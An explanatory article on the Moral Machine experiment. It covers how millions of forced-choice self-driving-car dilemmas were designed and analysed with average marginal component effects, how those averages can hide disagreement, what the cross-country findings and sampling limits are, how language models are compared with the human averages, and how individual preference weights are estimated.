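# Inferring people's moral priorities from large-scale forced-choice dilemmas

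## The Moral Machine and what it could reveal beneath people's answers

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes have failed and someone is bound to die. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched it in June 2016, and visitors made about 40 million decisions over the next eighteen months. Visitors only choose between two outcomes each time, but researchers have tried to infer from millions of these choices what people value and how strongly they value it.

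The dilemmas derive from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. People's verdicts shift with details that seem not to matter, so philosophers since the 1960s have worked through many variants, looking for a principle that would explain the whole pattern.

### What a visitor saw

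A session consisted of 13 dilemmas, each shown as two pictures of the same stretch of road. In one picture the car stays on course and kills one group of characters; in the other it swerves and kills a different group. The visitor answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a picture. According to the instructions on the Moral Machine site, the visitor watches from above, outside the scene, and will not be harmed. A skull marks each character who will die. The dilemmas include no uncertainty about who will die or whether the car has identified the characters correctly, for example as children or adults.

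Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, male and female doctors, executives and athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The question is a *forced choice* because it offers two options and no way to decline, call a tie or treat both sides alike. Visitors who thought the car should toss a coin had to pick a side or leave the site, and critics later disputed the lack of such an option.

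*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the project's main paper, lists nine *attributes*, or features that the designers varied between the options. Six belong to the characters: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. The other three belong to the situation: whether a group dies if the car stays on course or if it swerves, whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each session had 13 dilemmas, two focused on each of the six character attributes and one with completely random characters.

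To create a dilemma about age, according to Awad and colleagues, the Moral Machine's program drew a number from one to five and then drew that many pairs of characters of the same sex but different ages, such as a girl and an elderly woman. It put the younger member of each pair in one group and the older member in the other, so the two groups matched in size and sex. Across the six character attributes, this procedure allows 1,421,927 different line-ups. Each line-up could appear in 18 situations, because there were two options for which group dies if the car does nothing, three for whether either group is inside the car, and three for the traffic lights. That makes about 26 million dilemmas, so a visitor would rarely see the same one twice.

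The IBTimes UK news report *Who dies?* describes one of the Moral Machine's dilemmas. A car will hit either a girl crossing against a red light on one side of the road or an elderly woman crossing on green on the other. Most of the difficulties with the method already appear in this case, since age favours the girl, the law favours the woman, and one of the two is in the lane where the car is already heading.

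### Who built it, and for what

The idea for the Moral Machine came from Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab and two colleagues who studied moral psychology, Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff. They had just written a paper for the journal *Science* on the ethics of self-driving cars and wanted a follow-up that could vary many features of an accident at once. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, Awad and Dsouza recount building the site as a companion survey to that paper, modelling it on personality quizzes and designing it to be shared. It went online on 23 June 2016 and crashed half an hour later. Reddit's front page, Japanese Twitter and YouTubers who filmed themselves playing then brought waves of visitors, and by March 2017 the site was available in ten languages.

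In the interview *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, Awad said that to reach many people, the team had to make some decisions that were not ideal for a scientific experiment. The team kept text to a minimum and asked participants little about themselves.

The 2018 paper covers 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. An earlier manuscript by Awad and colleagues reports more than 2.3 million participants, which averages to about 17 answers each, a little over one session, so there is little data on any single person. The site stayed up after the study, and the interview with Awad, six years after the launch, gives a total of 100 million decisions from about eight million people.

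### Why infer values when one could ask

The platform also asked people directly what they value. From October 2016, visitors could fill in an optional survey with nine sliders, one for the importance of each attribute. Awad and colleagues call the slider answers "stated preferences" and left them out of their analysis. More broadly, a *stated preference* is any preference that a person gives in answer to a hypothetical question, whether by choosing an option or by describing a view. The clicks are also stated preferences in this sense, because the dilemmas were hypothetical. Usage varies, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how stable people's moral judgments are as guidance for AI, calls the preferences that it computes from participants' responses "revealed". The important distinction here is between a preference that someone describes and one that a researcher infers from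 their choices.

One reason to prefer the second kind is that people may not know their own trade-offs. Researchers hope to recover a *weight*, a number for how strongly a person's choices respond to an attribute. People can know that they care about both children and traffic law without knowing how many law-abiding adults it would take to outweigh one child. An influential school in psychology, going back to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, holds that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and make up their explanations afterwards.

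That view is probably too pessimistic. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 forced choices between options with nine attributes, then asked them what weights they thought they had used. They compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices. The average correlation for a participant ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across three studies, higher than the figure of about 0.44 that a panel of decision scientists had expected. But the options were homes to rent and films to watch, and the participants knew from the start that they should attend to how they were choosing. In the studies of homes, around half of them also relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Someone weighing a child's life against an old woman's right of way may have less insight into their own priorities, or may be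 less willing to share it.

The second reason to infer people's priorities from their choices is that people may be unwilling to state them. Few people would write in a survey that an executive's life matters more than a homeless person's, but they might choose that way in a dilemma. When the two sides differ in several attributes at once, a choice is somewhat less revealing to make, because any of those attributes could explain it. The Moral Machine disguised what it was measuring only modestly. A dilemma with three men on one side and three women on the other is fairly plainly about gender. At the end of each session, the site also showed visitors a summary, which they could share with friends, of whom they had spared most and which attributes had counted most with them, so anyone starting a second session knew how their choices would be summarized.

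Hardly anyone can rank nine considerations in the abstract, let alone say how they combine. Awad and Dsouza watched commenters propose rules such as minimising harm or making passengers bear the risk, and saw YouTubers who had settled on a set of rules grow more and more anxious as each new scenario undermined those rules. This is a good reason to present concrete cases. But people whose rules keep failing may have no settled ranking for the cases to uncover, and may be making one up as they go.

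### Why researchers in AI took up the method

AI alignment researchers try to build systems that act in accordance with human values. A list of weights is attractive for this purpose because, unlike an opinion survey, it yields a verdict on cases nobody has considered. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18.25 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million people to build a working program that can choose among any finite set of alternatives in real time.

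*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) gives two further reasons for its approach. Critics complain that deep neural networks are black boxes, whereas anyone can read a weight on "young" or "doctor". People also seem to learn moral principles from a few examples, and Kim and colleagues wanted a model that could learn a person's values from a few answers. They call the fitted weights "moral principles", but a weight describes how someone clicked, which may or may not reflect a principle that they hold.

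Awad and colleagues made a more political case, arguing that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should behave, the ethicists' work would be useless if citizens rejected the solution and refused to buy the cars. This is a reason to find out what the public thinks, without claiming that the public is right. Awad and Dsouza write that they were neither prescribing the use of the data to train real cars nor trying to replace moral philosophy. Rahwan told MIT News, in *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?*, that the aim was to identify which factors people think are important for such decisions.

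Others have been less reserved, and researchers still use both the data and the design. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a study of collective decision-making, represents each of 137 countries as a single voter with 24 weights fitted to its residents' Moral Machine answers. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models 10,000 dilemmas with the same nine attributes and scores each model by how closely its pattern of answers matches the human average. Both treat the pattern in people's answers as a fair proxy for their moral preferences, but whether it is one depends on what the answers are meant to represent.

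### Four things "deeper" could mean

In the earlier dilemma, a girl crosses on red and an elderly woman crosses on green. If a man visiting the site spares the girl, a researcher could be trying to learn any of four things about what lies behind his answer.

The first is a weight that he could not report. If nothing else affected his choice, the click implies that youth matters more to him than lawful crossing, but one click cannot show how much more. A researcher could add a second elderly woman, then a third, until he changed his choice. The number needed would give some measure of how much youth matters to him relative to lawful crossing and the number of people. He probably could not have given that number in advance.

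Alternatively, the researcher may want the general rule behind the visitor's choice, which would specify when an attribute should count at all as well as how much it moves him. Perhaps the visitor thinks that a child is not to blame for running a red light. He may want to save as many years of life as possible. Or he may hold that a car should always go straight on, and the elderly woman was in its lane. Awad and colleagues mention this last rule as one that visitors were free to follow. All three rules lead to the same choice here, so only other cases can distinguish them. Suppose the girl were a woman of thirty, still crossing on red. If the visitor excuses children but otherwise sides with the law-abiding, he will now spare the elderly woman. If he is counting years of life, he will still spare the younger one.

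A third target is a stable disposition that would also predict our visitor's choices next month or in another setting. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Moral Machine site carried a questionnaire about who should get a scarce ventilator, and one of its sliders concerned how many years patients were likely to live after the illness. Our visitor might spare the girl from the car and still set that slider to zero. If so, his click reflected something about cars, the cartoons or that particular afternoon, and a researcher who took it for his general view of age would mispredict his choices in a hospital. Awad and colleagues conceded in their manuscript that preferences about cars might change once real cars had killed identifiable people.

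The last is a *considered value*, one that he endorses after reflection. He might look over his record, see that he has favoured the young every time, and disown that preference. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving also ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises this objection to the Moral Machine, arguing that people may base their preferences on personal desires and prejudices instead of values such as equality and justice. A preference can be a prejudice even if a researcher estimates it precisely, finds it unchanged a year later and uses it to predict behaviour elsewhere. The data can also misrepresent a considered value, because someone who believes that the girl and the woman have equal claims must still click on one of them. That choice will be recorded as a preference about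 age or law, although the person's considered value was equality.

The sliders were the platform's closest thing to a question about considered values. Some visitors set them after seeing the summary of their choices, so they could compare how they had decided with how they saw themselves. But visitors used the sliders to rate how important each attribute *had been* in their decisions, and the survey had no question about whether it should have been important.

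## How average effects are computed from random dilemmas, and what they hide

A single choice cannot show whether a visitor spared a girl because of her age or because of the car's lane. Awad and colleagues therefore averaged over millions of dilemmas in which such features varied independently, so that the effects of the lane and the traffic lights would cancel out, leaving the effect of age. They used *conjoint analysis*, in which researchers vary many attributes at random and estimate from people's choices how much each one matters. Market researchers have long used it to learn which product features buyers care about, and political scientists use it to study how voters choose between candidates.

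### From clicks to an average effect

The method gives one number per attribute, the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which the political scientists Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto introduced in 2014. It measures how much changing that attribute of an option changes the probability that people choose the option, averaged over people and over the other attributes.

To see what this means for age, take a group of pedestrians and hold its circumstances fixed. Say that it is crossing on green, that the group opposite is crossing on red, and that the car is heading towards the first group. In one version of the dilemma the first group is young and the group opposite is old. In the other version the two groups have swapped ages and nothing else has changed. Let $c$ stand for the circumstances, and let $Y_i(\text{young},c)$ be 1 if person $i$ would spare the first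 group when it is young and 0 if not. Define $Y_i(\text{old},c)$ in the same way for the version in which the first group is old. With $N$ people, and with $p(c)$ for how often the program produces circumstances $c$, the AMCE of youth is

$$\text{AMCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{c} p(c)\,\big[\,Y_i(\text{young},c) - Y_i(\text{old},c)\,\big]$$

The difference in brackets is always 1 for someone who spares the young in every case. It is 0 at every crossing with a signal for someone who always sides with whoever has the green light, because swapping the ages would not change their answer.

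Hardly anyone sees both versions of a dilemma, so researchers cannot observe the bracketed term for a single person. They can still estimate its average because the program assigns circumstances at random, which gives young and old groups the same mix of green lights, red lights and lanes. Researchers estimate the AMCE by taking the share of young groups that visitors spared and subtracting the share of old groups spared.

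Suppose a researcher had instead taken the dilemmas from police reports, and the younger person had crossed on red in three-quarters of them. A visitor who cared only about the law would spare the older person in those cases and the younger person in the rest. The same subtraction would give −0.5 for youth, which looks like a strong bias against the young even though this visitor ignores age. When the green light is assigned at random, the young have it half the time, and this visitor's age effect is zero.

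This method assumes that a visitor's answer to one dilemma doesn't depend on the dilemmas before it or on which outcome appears on the left of the screen. It also assumes that the random draw worked as intended, which might not be true if, for example, visitors gave up more often on some kinds of dilemma than on others. Awad and colleagues tested these assumptions by comparing estimates from different stages of a session and from the two sides of the screen, and by recalculating the effects with the mix of dilemmas that the program should have produced. The estimates stayed much the same. The effects also ranked in the same order when the researchers used only first sessions, before the site had shown anyone a summary of their choices. Effects were larger among visitors who opened the written description of the characters, so unclear drawings probably did not inflate the published figures,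 though visitors chose whether to open it.

The method requires no assumptions about how a person weighs age against the law, or whether they weigh them at all. This makes the estimate robust, but an AMCE therefore does not show how any individual combines the two.

### What visitors preferred

The AMCE for age was 0.49, with a standard error of 0.0008. In an age dilemma, one group is younger and exactly one group survives, so the probabilities of sparing the younger and older groups add up to one. A difference of 0.49 between them means that visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with those from conjoint studies of elections, which usually draw each candidate's attributes separately, so both candidates in a pair can be young. If half the candidates in such a study were young, the same preferences would give an effect half as large.

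The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and younger people over older people. The preference for pedestrians crossing legally was moderate. Visitors also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues describe these effects as weaker but clear. The weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course.

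The researchers also compared individual characters, using cases where a character was alone on one side. The probability that visitors would spare a girl was 0.15 higher than for an adult man or woman. A baby in a stroller, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman ranked highest, while a criminal ranked below a dog and just above a cat.

The design of the dilemmas helped to produce the order of the nine effects, so that order can't simply be read as the order of people's priorities. In an age dilemma the two groups were always the same size, so visitors weighed age against the traffic lights, the lane and who was in the car, but never against the number of lives. A choice between one child and two pensioners came up rarely, and only by chance in the single random dilemma of each session. The law, by contrast, varied across all the dilemmas, including those between humans and pets. Choosing to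 save a jaywalking human over a law-abiding dog pulls the average effect of the law towards zero, even if the person choosing cares a good deal about the law when both sides are human.

Awad and colleagues then tested whether the effects depended on respondents' age, gender, education, income, politics or religion, using the 492,921 people who had filled in an optional survey on these characteristics. They found no coefficient as large as 0.1. Men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, by 0.06. The published article writes this figure as "0.06%", but a coefficient of 0.06 on a yes-or-no outcome would normally mean six percentage points. A rise of one standard deviation in religiosity went with 0.09 more inclination to spare humans over pets and, according to the authors' manuscript, 0.08 less inclination to spare the lawful. No characteristic reversed a preference, and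 older respondents still spared the young on average.

Awad and colleagues conclude that individual variations are "not essential information for policymakers", but their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. The analysis shows that men and women, or rich and poor, have similar averages, not that individuals agree. People may disagree sharply about age in ways unrelated to their income or religion. If 60% of men and 60% of women held one view and the rest held the opposite, gender would have no effect.

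### Five people whose average misleads

A small example shows how much disagreement an average can conceal. Five people face dilemmas between one young person and one old person. Half of the dilemmas have no crossing signal. In a quarter, only the young person is crossing legally, and in the other quarter, only the old person is. Two of the five always spare the young person. The other three spare whoever is crossing legally and, when there is no signal, spare the old person.

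| Situation | Share of dilemmas | Who spares the young person |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 1/2 | 2 of 5 |
| Only the young person crosses legally | 1/4 | 5 of 5 |
| Only the old person crosses legally | 1/4 | 2 of 5 |

Over the whole set, the young receive 55% of the choices and the old 45%, so the AMCE is +0.1 in favour of the young. But when only age differs, three of the five would spare the old. If the group decided each dilemma by majority vote, the old person would survive in three-quarters of them.

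The average is positive because age decides more of some people's answers than of others'. Two people always spare the young, so swapping the ages changes their answer every time, and each contributes +1. Swapping the ages changes the other three people's answers only when there is no signal, so each contributes −0.5. The total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and dividing by five people gives 0.1.

The result also depends on how often the program includes a traffic light. These five people would produce an AMCE of −0.2 if no crossing had a traffic light and +0.4 if every crossing had one. The same preferences could therefore lead a researcher to report that the public favours the old or that it strongly favours the young.

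Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that this is a general problem. The AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference even when all participants have consistent preferences. In their example, which Imai (2020) reproduces in *Conjoint Controversy*, five voters choose between candidates. Three voters care most about party and, within a party, prefer men. The other two care most about gender and prefer women. A majority favours the man whenever both candidates belong to the same party, but the AMCE for being male is −1/15. This happens because the AMCE works like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. A voter who ranks every woman above every man therefore moves the total further than one who uses gender only to break ties.

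Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, with their colleague Bansak, defended the measure by replying, in Imai's summary, that the AMCE is a difference in vote share and that this was its original interpretation. This is a good answer for a student of elections, because an attribute's value to a candidate depends on how many votes it brings in, and a preference that most voters hold but rarely act on brings in few. The same could be true of dilemmas. Nearly everyone might prefer, other things being equal, that the car not swerve. If that preference only ever breaks ties, it will seldom decide who lives, and an AMCE near zero fairly describes how little it matters to the outcome.

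Imai concludes that the claims on both sides are true and that the two camps disagree only about which quantity is more useful, which depends on the application. For the Moral Machine, researchers can use the AMCE to predict how many people would object to a car's decisions over a long run of similar dilemmas. The AMCE does not directly show what most people value, although a sentence such as "people prefer to spare the young" suggests that it does.

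Even the vote-share interpretation is harder to apply to cars than to candidates. Imai warns researchers against giving every combination of attributes the same probability without a justification. Election researchers can imitate the mix of candidates who actually stand for office, but nobody has a comparable list of fatal crashes in which a car could spare only one group or another, and Awad and colleagues call the frequency of such cases extremely hard to estimate. The Moral Machine's averages therefore describe opinion over a mix of dilemmas that its designers made up.

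Abramson and colleagues give a method for bounding the share of participants who prefer a feature, and a crude version of it shows how far the figure for age could mislead about the majority. Nobody can contribute more than +1 to the average, so if each visitor counts equally, an AMCE of 0.49 requires at least 49% of them to favour the young. It is also possible that all of them favour the young, but spare the older group in about a quarter of dilemmas because something else outweighs age. A narrow majority against the young is barely possible in theory, but it would require practically everyone else to ignore the law, the lane and everything besides age, which is hard to believe. For weak effects the same reasoning rules out very little. We can infer almost nothing from a small average preference for pedestrians, for instance, about what most visitors would do when all else is equal.

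To replace these bounds with an actual share, researchers would have to estimate each visitor's preferences. A visitor who completed one session saw only two dilemmas devoted to age, so estimating those preferences requires a statistical model of individual respondents.

### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues also calculated the nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They rescaled each effect to show how far a country was above or below the others, relative to the usual spread between countries. They then used an algorithm to merge similar countries step by step into larger groups.

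The countries fell into three large groups. The Western group contains North America and much of Europe, with smaller Scandinavian and Commonwealth groups within it. The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French rule. Preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets than the other groups, and a stronger preference for women and fit people. All three groups had similar preferences for sparing pedestrians and people obeying the law. The same groups appeared when the researchers excluded everyone who had read the written descriptions, so differences in translation are unlikely to explain them.

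Rescaling makes these contrasts look starker than they are. The project's website scores each country from 0, the weakest preference among 117 countries, to 1, the strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) lists scores for sparing more people of 0.68 for the United States, 0.53 for Mexico, 0.21 for China and 0.00 for Japan. Japan's zero means that its preference for sparing more people was the weakest of the 117, not that Japanese visitors were indifferent to numbers. Ng and Kasneci point out that respondents in every country leaned towards sparing the larger group, the younger and the higher in status, and that countries differed only in how strongly.

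Some of the national estimates are also imprecise. A country with 100 respondents, each giving the site's average of about 17 answers, would have supplied around 260 answers to age dilemmas. The margin of error on its AMCE for age would then be about ±0.1, which is large when comparing countries that differ only modestly.

Still, the differences correlated with measures independent of the website, so they were not just noise. The table gives Spearman's rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

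| Trait of the country | Moral Machine preference | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more people | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Sparing the lawful | 0.30 | 122 |
| GDP per head | Sparing the lawful | 0.34 | 110 |
| Economic inequality | Sparing high status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |
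| Cultural distance from the United States | Distance from the United States on all nine effects | 0.49 | 72 |

The cultural distances in the last row come from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. The more a country's survey answers resembled American ones, the more its Moral Machine respondents made the same choices as Americans.

Differences between countries' answers may not reflect differences in values. Awad and colleagues say they do not try to identify the mechanism behind the correlations, but they suggest that people in countries with weaker institutions are more tolerant of jaywalkers because they are used to seeing people break rules and go unpunished. If so, a respondent in a city where everyone ignores traffic lights and a respondent in Zurich might both believe that people who recklessly endanger themselves have a weaker claim to protection,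 but disagree about whether crossing on red is reckless.

The correlation of 0.41 with inequality is also consistent with more than one explanation. Awad and colleagues propose that daily encounters with inequality may influence people's moral preferences, or that a society's egalitarian norms may shape both its income distribution and its citizens' choices. The choices express something like a shared value under the second explanation, but under the first they may express a habit of deference that the same visitors would be embarrassed to find in themselves.

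### Who chose to take part

More basically, the differences between countries may reflect who found the website in each one. Visitors selected themselves, coming because a friend had shared a link or a YouTuber had played the game. Those who filled in the survey were mostly men, mostly in their twenties or thirties and mostly college-educated. Such people are fairly ordinary internet users in a rich country but may be an unusual elite in a poor one, so a correlation with national wealth could partly reflect how unusual the visitors were.

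Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is self-selected but give several reasons for trusting it. They argue that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been extremely difficult, and that testing each sample with a nine-attribute design would have been nearly impossible. They take the match between their results and established cultural groupings and economic statistics as a sign that the data are reliable. They also reweighted the American survey-takers to match the US population in age, gender, income and education. The effects kept their direction and order, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. They suggest that their visitors resemble the people most likely to buy self-driving cars early, but add that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word.

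The reweighting is somewhat reassuring. It fits the finding that demographics made little difference, and that finding also counts against the idea that the visitors' wealth explains the national patterns. But reweighting can correct only for measured characteristics. If people who enjoy moral puzzles are more willing than others to trade lives against one another, giving more weight to the older women among them will not remove that bias. The match with outside statistics is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a selected sample can rank countries correctly while getting the level of every preference wrong.

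A second study from the same website shows how a pattern in responses can be reliable even when the exact levels are uncertain. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, used 70,000 responses to three classic trolley problems, collected between June 2017 and March 2019. In Switch, the standard version, a man can divert a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five people, who survive only because the one person's body stops the boxcar. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person off a bridge into the boxcar's path to save the five.

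Averaged over countries, 81% of participants approved of the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. All 42 countries showed the same order. Awad and colleagues infer that the order reflects basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. However, selection may make countries look more alike than they are. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who completed a survey, 75% were men and 36% were young, college-educated men. Young graduates who use the same websites may resemble one another more than they resemble their neighbours. Smaller studies with other samples had already found Switch more acceptable than Footbridge in at least 30 countries, so that part of the order probably holds. The 51% for Footbridge is less certain, and Awad and colleagues say it may partly reflect who took part.

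Approval varied between countries and rose with *relational mobility*, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. The correlation was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Earlier experiments found that people who endorse such sacrifices come across as less trustworthy. That is a bigger problem for someone who cannot easily replace the friends they alienate, so people in low-mobility societies have more reason to reject the sacrifice. Awad and colleagues suggest that these people may privately approve of it but avoid expressing an unpopular opinion, or that the pressure may have changed what they think. The national averages look the same either way, so researchers cannot use them alone to tell whether people's answers reflect their values.

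### A yardstick for language models

Despite these doubts, the 2018 averages have become a standard against which researchers measure AI systems. They calculate a language model's nine AMCEs from its answers, as if it were a population of respondents, and compare them with the human ones. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* treats each set of nine numbers as a point in space and measures the straight-line distance between the model's point and the human point:

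$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}\big(\text{AMCE}_k^{\text{model}} - \text{AMCE}_k^{\text{human}}\big)^2}$$

Across 75 model configurations, most released in 2024 and 2025, larger models came closer to the human point, but a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21%. Models that reason at length before answering were closer than others of similar size, and the advantage was greatest among small models.

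The study calls this distance a measure of "alignment", by which it means correspondence with a largely Western set of answers, not with a universal moral standard. To account for differences between countries, Ng and Kasneci had four models decide whom a robot should help first, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They then checked whether the strength of the models' preferences followed the order of the Moral Machine's country scores. The preferences matched that order poorly, and worst in Chinese and Japanese. Ng and Kasneci treat the country scores as a description of what people chose in 2016 and 2017, and explicitly not as moral ground truth.

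A model could also match the human averages closely without answering as people do, because the averages combine the answers of people who disagree. In the example of the five people, a program that spared the young person at random 55% of the time, whatever the lights showed, would match their age effect exactly, though none of the five answers that way. Real models can also resemble the human average and still behave quite unlike the human population. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, tested three models that are now old, of which GPT-4o was the closest to the human averages, at a distance of 0.85. When they instructed it to answer as a conservative or as a progressive, the two versions were 0.48 apart, and the progressive one reversed the preference for high-status characters. Among the human respondents, politics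 made little difference and did not reverse any preference.

The distance also penalises a model for every departure from average human preferences, including departures that many people would welcome. A model that obeyed the German ethics commission's rule against distinguishing people by personal features would have an age effect of zero. That alone would put it at least 0.49 from the human point, and ignoring gender, fitness and status would push it further away. By this measure, it would be less aligned with human preferences than a model that saved executives at the expense of homeless people.

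## Estimating how much weight each person gives to each consideration

Researchers can infer one visitor's preferences from a dozen or so choices only by assuming something about how that visitor decides. The two best-known attempts with Moral Machine data start from a *random utility model*, in which each option has a score and a person chooses the higher-scoring option more often, but not always. Economists use these models to study how people choose between trains, schools or products.

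### How scores become probabilities

*A step-by-step guide to design, implement, and analyze a discrete choice experiment* (2020) divides an option's score into two parts. Researchers calculate the first by multiplying each of the option's attributes by the weight the person gives it and adding the results. The second covers whatever they cannot observe, such as a lapse of attention or a consideration missing from the list of attributes, and they treat it as random.

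For choices between two options, the simplest version is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It makes the log-odds of choosing option A over option B equal to the difference between their scores, $s_A$ and $s_B$, so the probability of choosing A is

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Suppose a visitor must spare either the girl crossing on red or the elderly woman crossing on green, and the two are otherwise alike. If the visitor gives youth a weight of 1.0 and lawful crossing a weight of 0.6, the girl scores 1.0 and the woman 0.6. The difference of 0.4 means a 60% chance that the visitor spares the girl. If both were crossing on green, the difference would be 1.0 and the chance 73%.

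The fitted weights measure how reliably people favour one group over another, not how much more they value it. If people spare the young nine times out of ten when all else is equal, the fitted weight on youth is 2.2, the natural logarithm of nine. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* warns, in discussing a similar model for allocating kidneys, that a preference of this strength does not make a young patient nine times as valuable as an old one. Someone who thought all lives very nearly equal, but always used age to break the tie, would have a very large weight on youth.

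### Strong preferences and careful answers look alike

Now double both weights, to 2.0 and 1.2. The gap between the scores doubles to 0.8, and the visitor spares the girl 69% of the time. Perhaps this visitor cares twice as much about both considerations. But someone who cares exactly as much as before and answers more carefully would also spare her 69% of the time. To see why, write $\sigma$ for the typical size of the random part of the score, $w$ for the weights and $\Delta x$ for the differences in attributes between the options:

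$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\Delta x)/\sigma}}$$

This formula divides every weight by $\sigma$, so weights of 2.0 and 1.2 with a $\sigma$ of 1 give the same probabilities in every dilemma as weights of 1.0 and 0.6 with a $\sigma$ of 0.5. We could estimate the 69% precisely by showing the visitor the same dilemma a thousand times, but we still couldn't distinguish the two cases. Statisticians say that the overall size of the weights is not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

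Researchers get around the problem by convention. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of research on school choice, notes that researchers have to fix both a zero point and a unit before they can estimate preferences in a random utility model. They usually set $\sigma$ to 1, so the weights are in units of noise. The shape of the noise is also a convention. The voting-based system uses a normal distribution instead of the one behind the Bradley-Terry formula, so weights of 1.0 and 0.6 give the girl a 66% chance instead of 60%.

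Choices do determine the *ratios* between weights. In both cases above, youth matters 1.67 times as much as lawful crossing. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, makes this point about transport research, where the useful ratio is how much money a traveller would pay to save time. Multiplying all of a person's weights by the same positive number leaves these ratios unchanged, and any attribute can serve as the unit.

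Lives are an obvious unit for the Moral Machine. Suppose that our visitor also gives each life a weight of 0.5, and that youth and lawfulness count once per group. One girl crossing on red then scores 1.5, and $n$ elderly women crossing on green score $0.6 + 0.5n$. The scores are equal when $n$ is 1.8, so the visitor will lean towards the girl if the other group is one elderly woman and towards the women if there are two. Doubling every weight leaves the 1.8 unchanged.

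Comparing raw weights between people is riskier. If Ana's weight on youth is 2.0 and Ben's is 1.0, Ana may care more about youth or may just have paid more attention. Statisticians have built models meant to separate these explanations. In *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?*, Hess and John Rose accept that some people's answers are noisier than others' but argue that trying to separate this noise from differences in priorities is misguided.

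Noise also changes the average effects that Awad and colleagues computed. If half of a country's visitors had clicked at random, all nine of its effects would be half as large as those of its attentive visitors, and the country would look more indifferent than it is. Because random clicking shrinks every effect by the same proportion, it cannot explain why the Eastern group of countries had a much weaker preference for sparing the young but a typical preference for sparing people crossing legally.

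### Making thirteen answers enough

A single session is not enough by itself to estimate even the ratios between a visitor's weights. Kim and colleagues wanted to estimate 18 weights for each person, but a session has only 13 dilemmas. Many different sets of weights will nearly always reproduce all 13 answers but predict different answers to the next dilemma. If a visitor spared the young every time, the weight on youth also has no best estimate, because a larger one always fits slightly better.

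Kim and colleagues describe each outcome by 24 counts, which cover the 20 characters and aspects of the situation such as how many people are crossing on red. A table of zeros and ones converts these counts into 18 more abstract features. A female doctor adds one to "female" and one to "doctor", and two elderly men and an elderly woman add three to "old". Because characters share features, a choice about a girl is also evidence about how the visitor would treat a boy. The score of an outcome is the weighted sum of its 18 features, and the logistic formula turns the difference between the two outcomes' scores into the probability that the visitor would make the car swerve.

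They then linked the visitors to one another. Their model assumes that visitors belong to a group, such as a country or a culture, and that each member's weights are a random draw from a distribution that the whole group shares:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

Here $w_i$ is the list of person $i$'s 18 weights, and $w^g$ is the group's average, which Kim and colleagues call the group norm. The matrix $\Sigma^g$ describes how much members' weights differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. If people who care a lot about babies also tend to care a lot about pregnant women, a visitor's answer about a baby helps predict their answer about a pregnant woman.

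The program estimates the group's average, its spread and every member's weights at the same time. It uses *Bayesian inference*, which combines an initial assumption about how likely each value is with how probable the actual clicks would be if that value were correct. The approach is *hierarchical* because the individual weights depend on the group's average and spread, which the program also estimates. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with 99 visitors from Denmark, using all 1,287 of their answers to estimate each person's weights.

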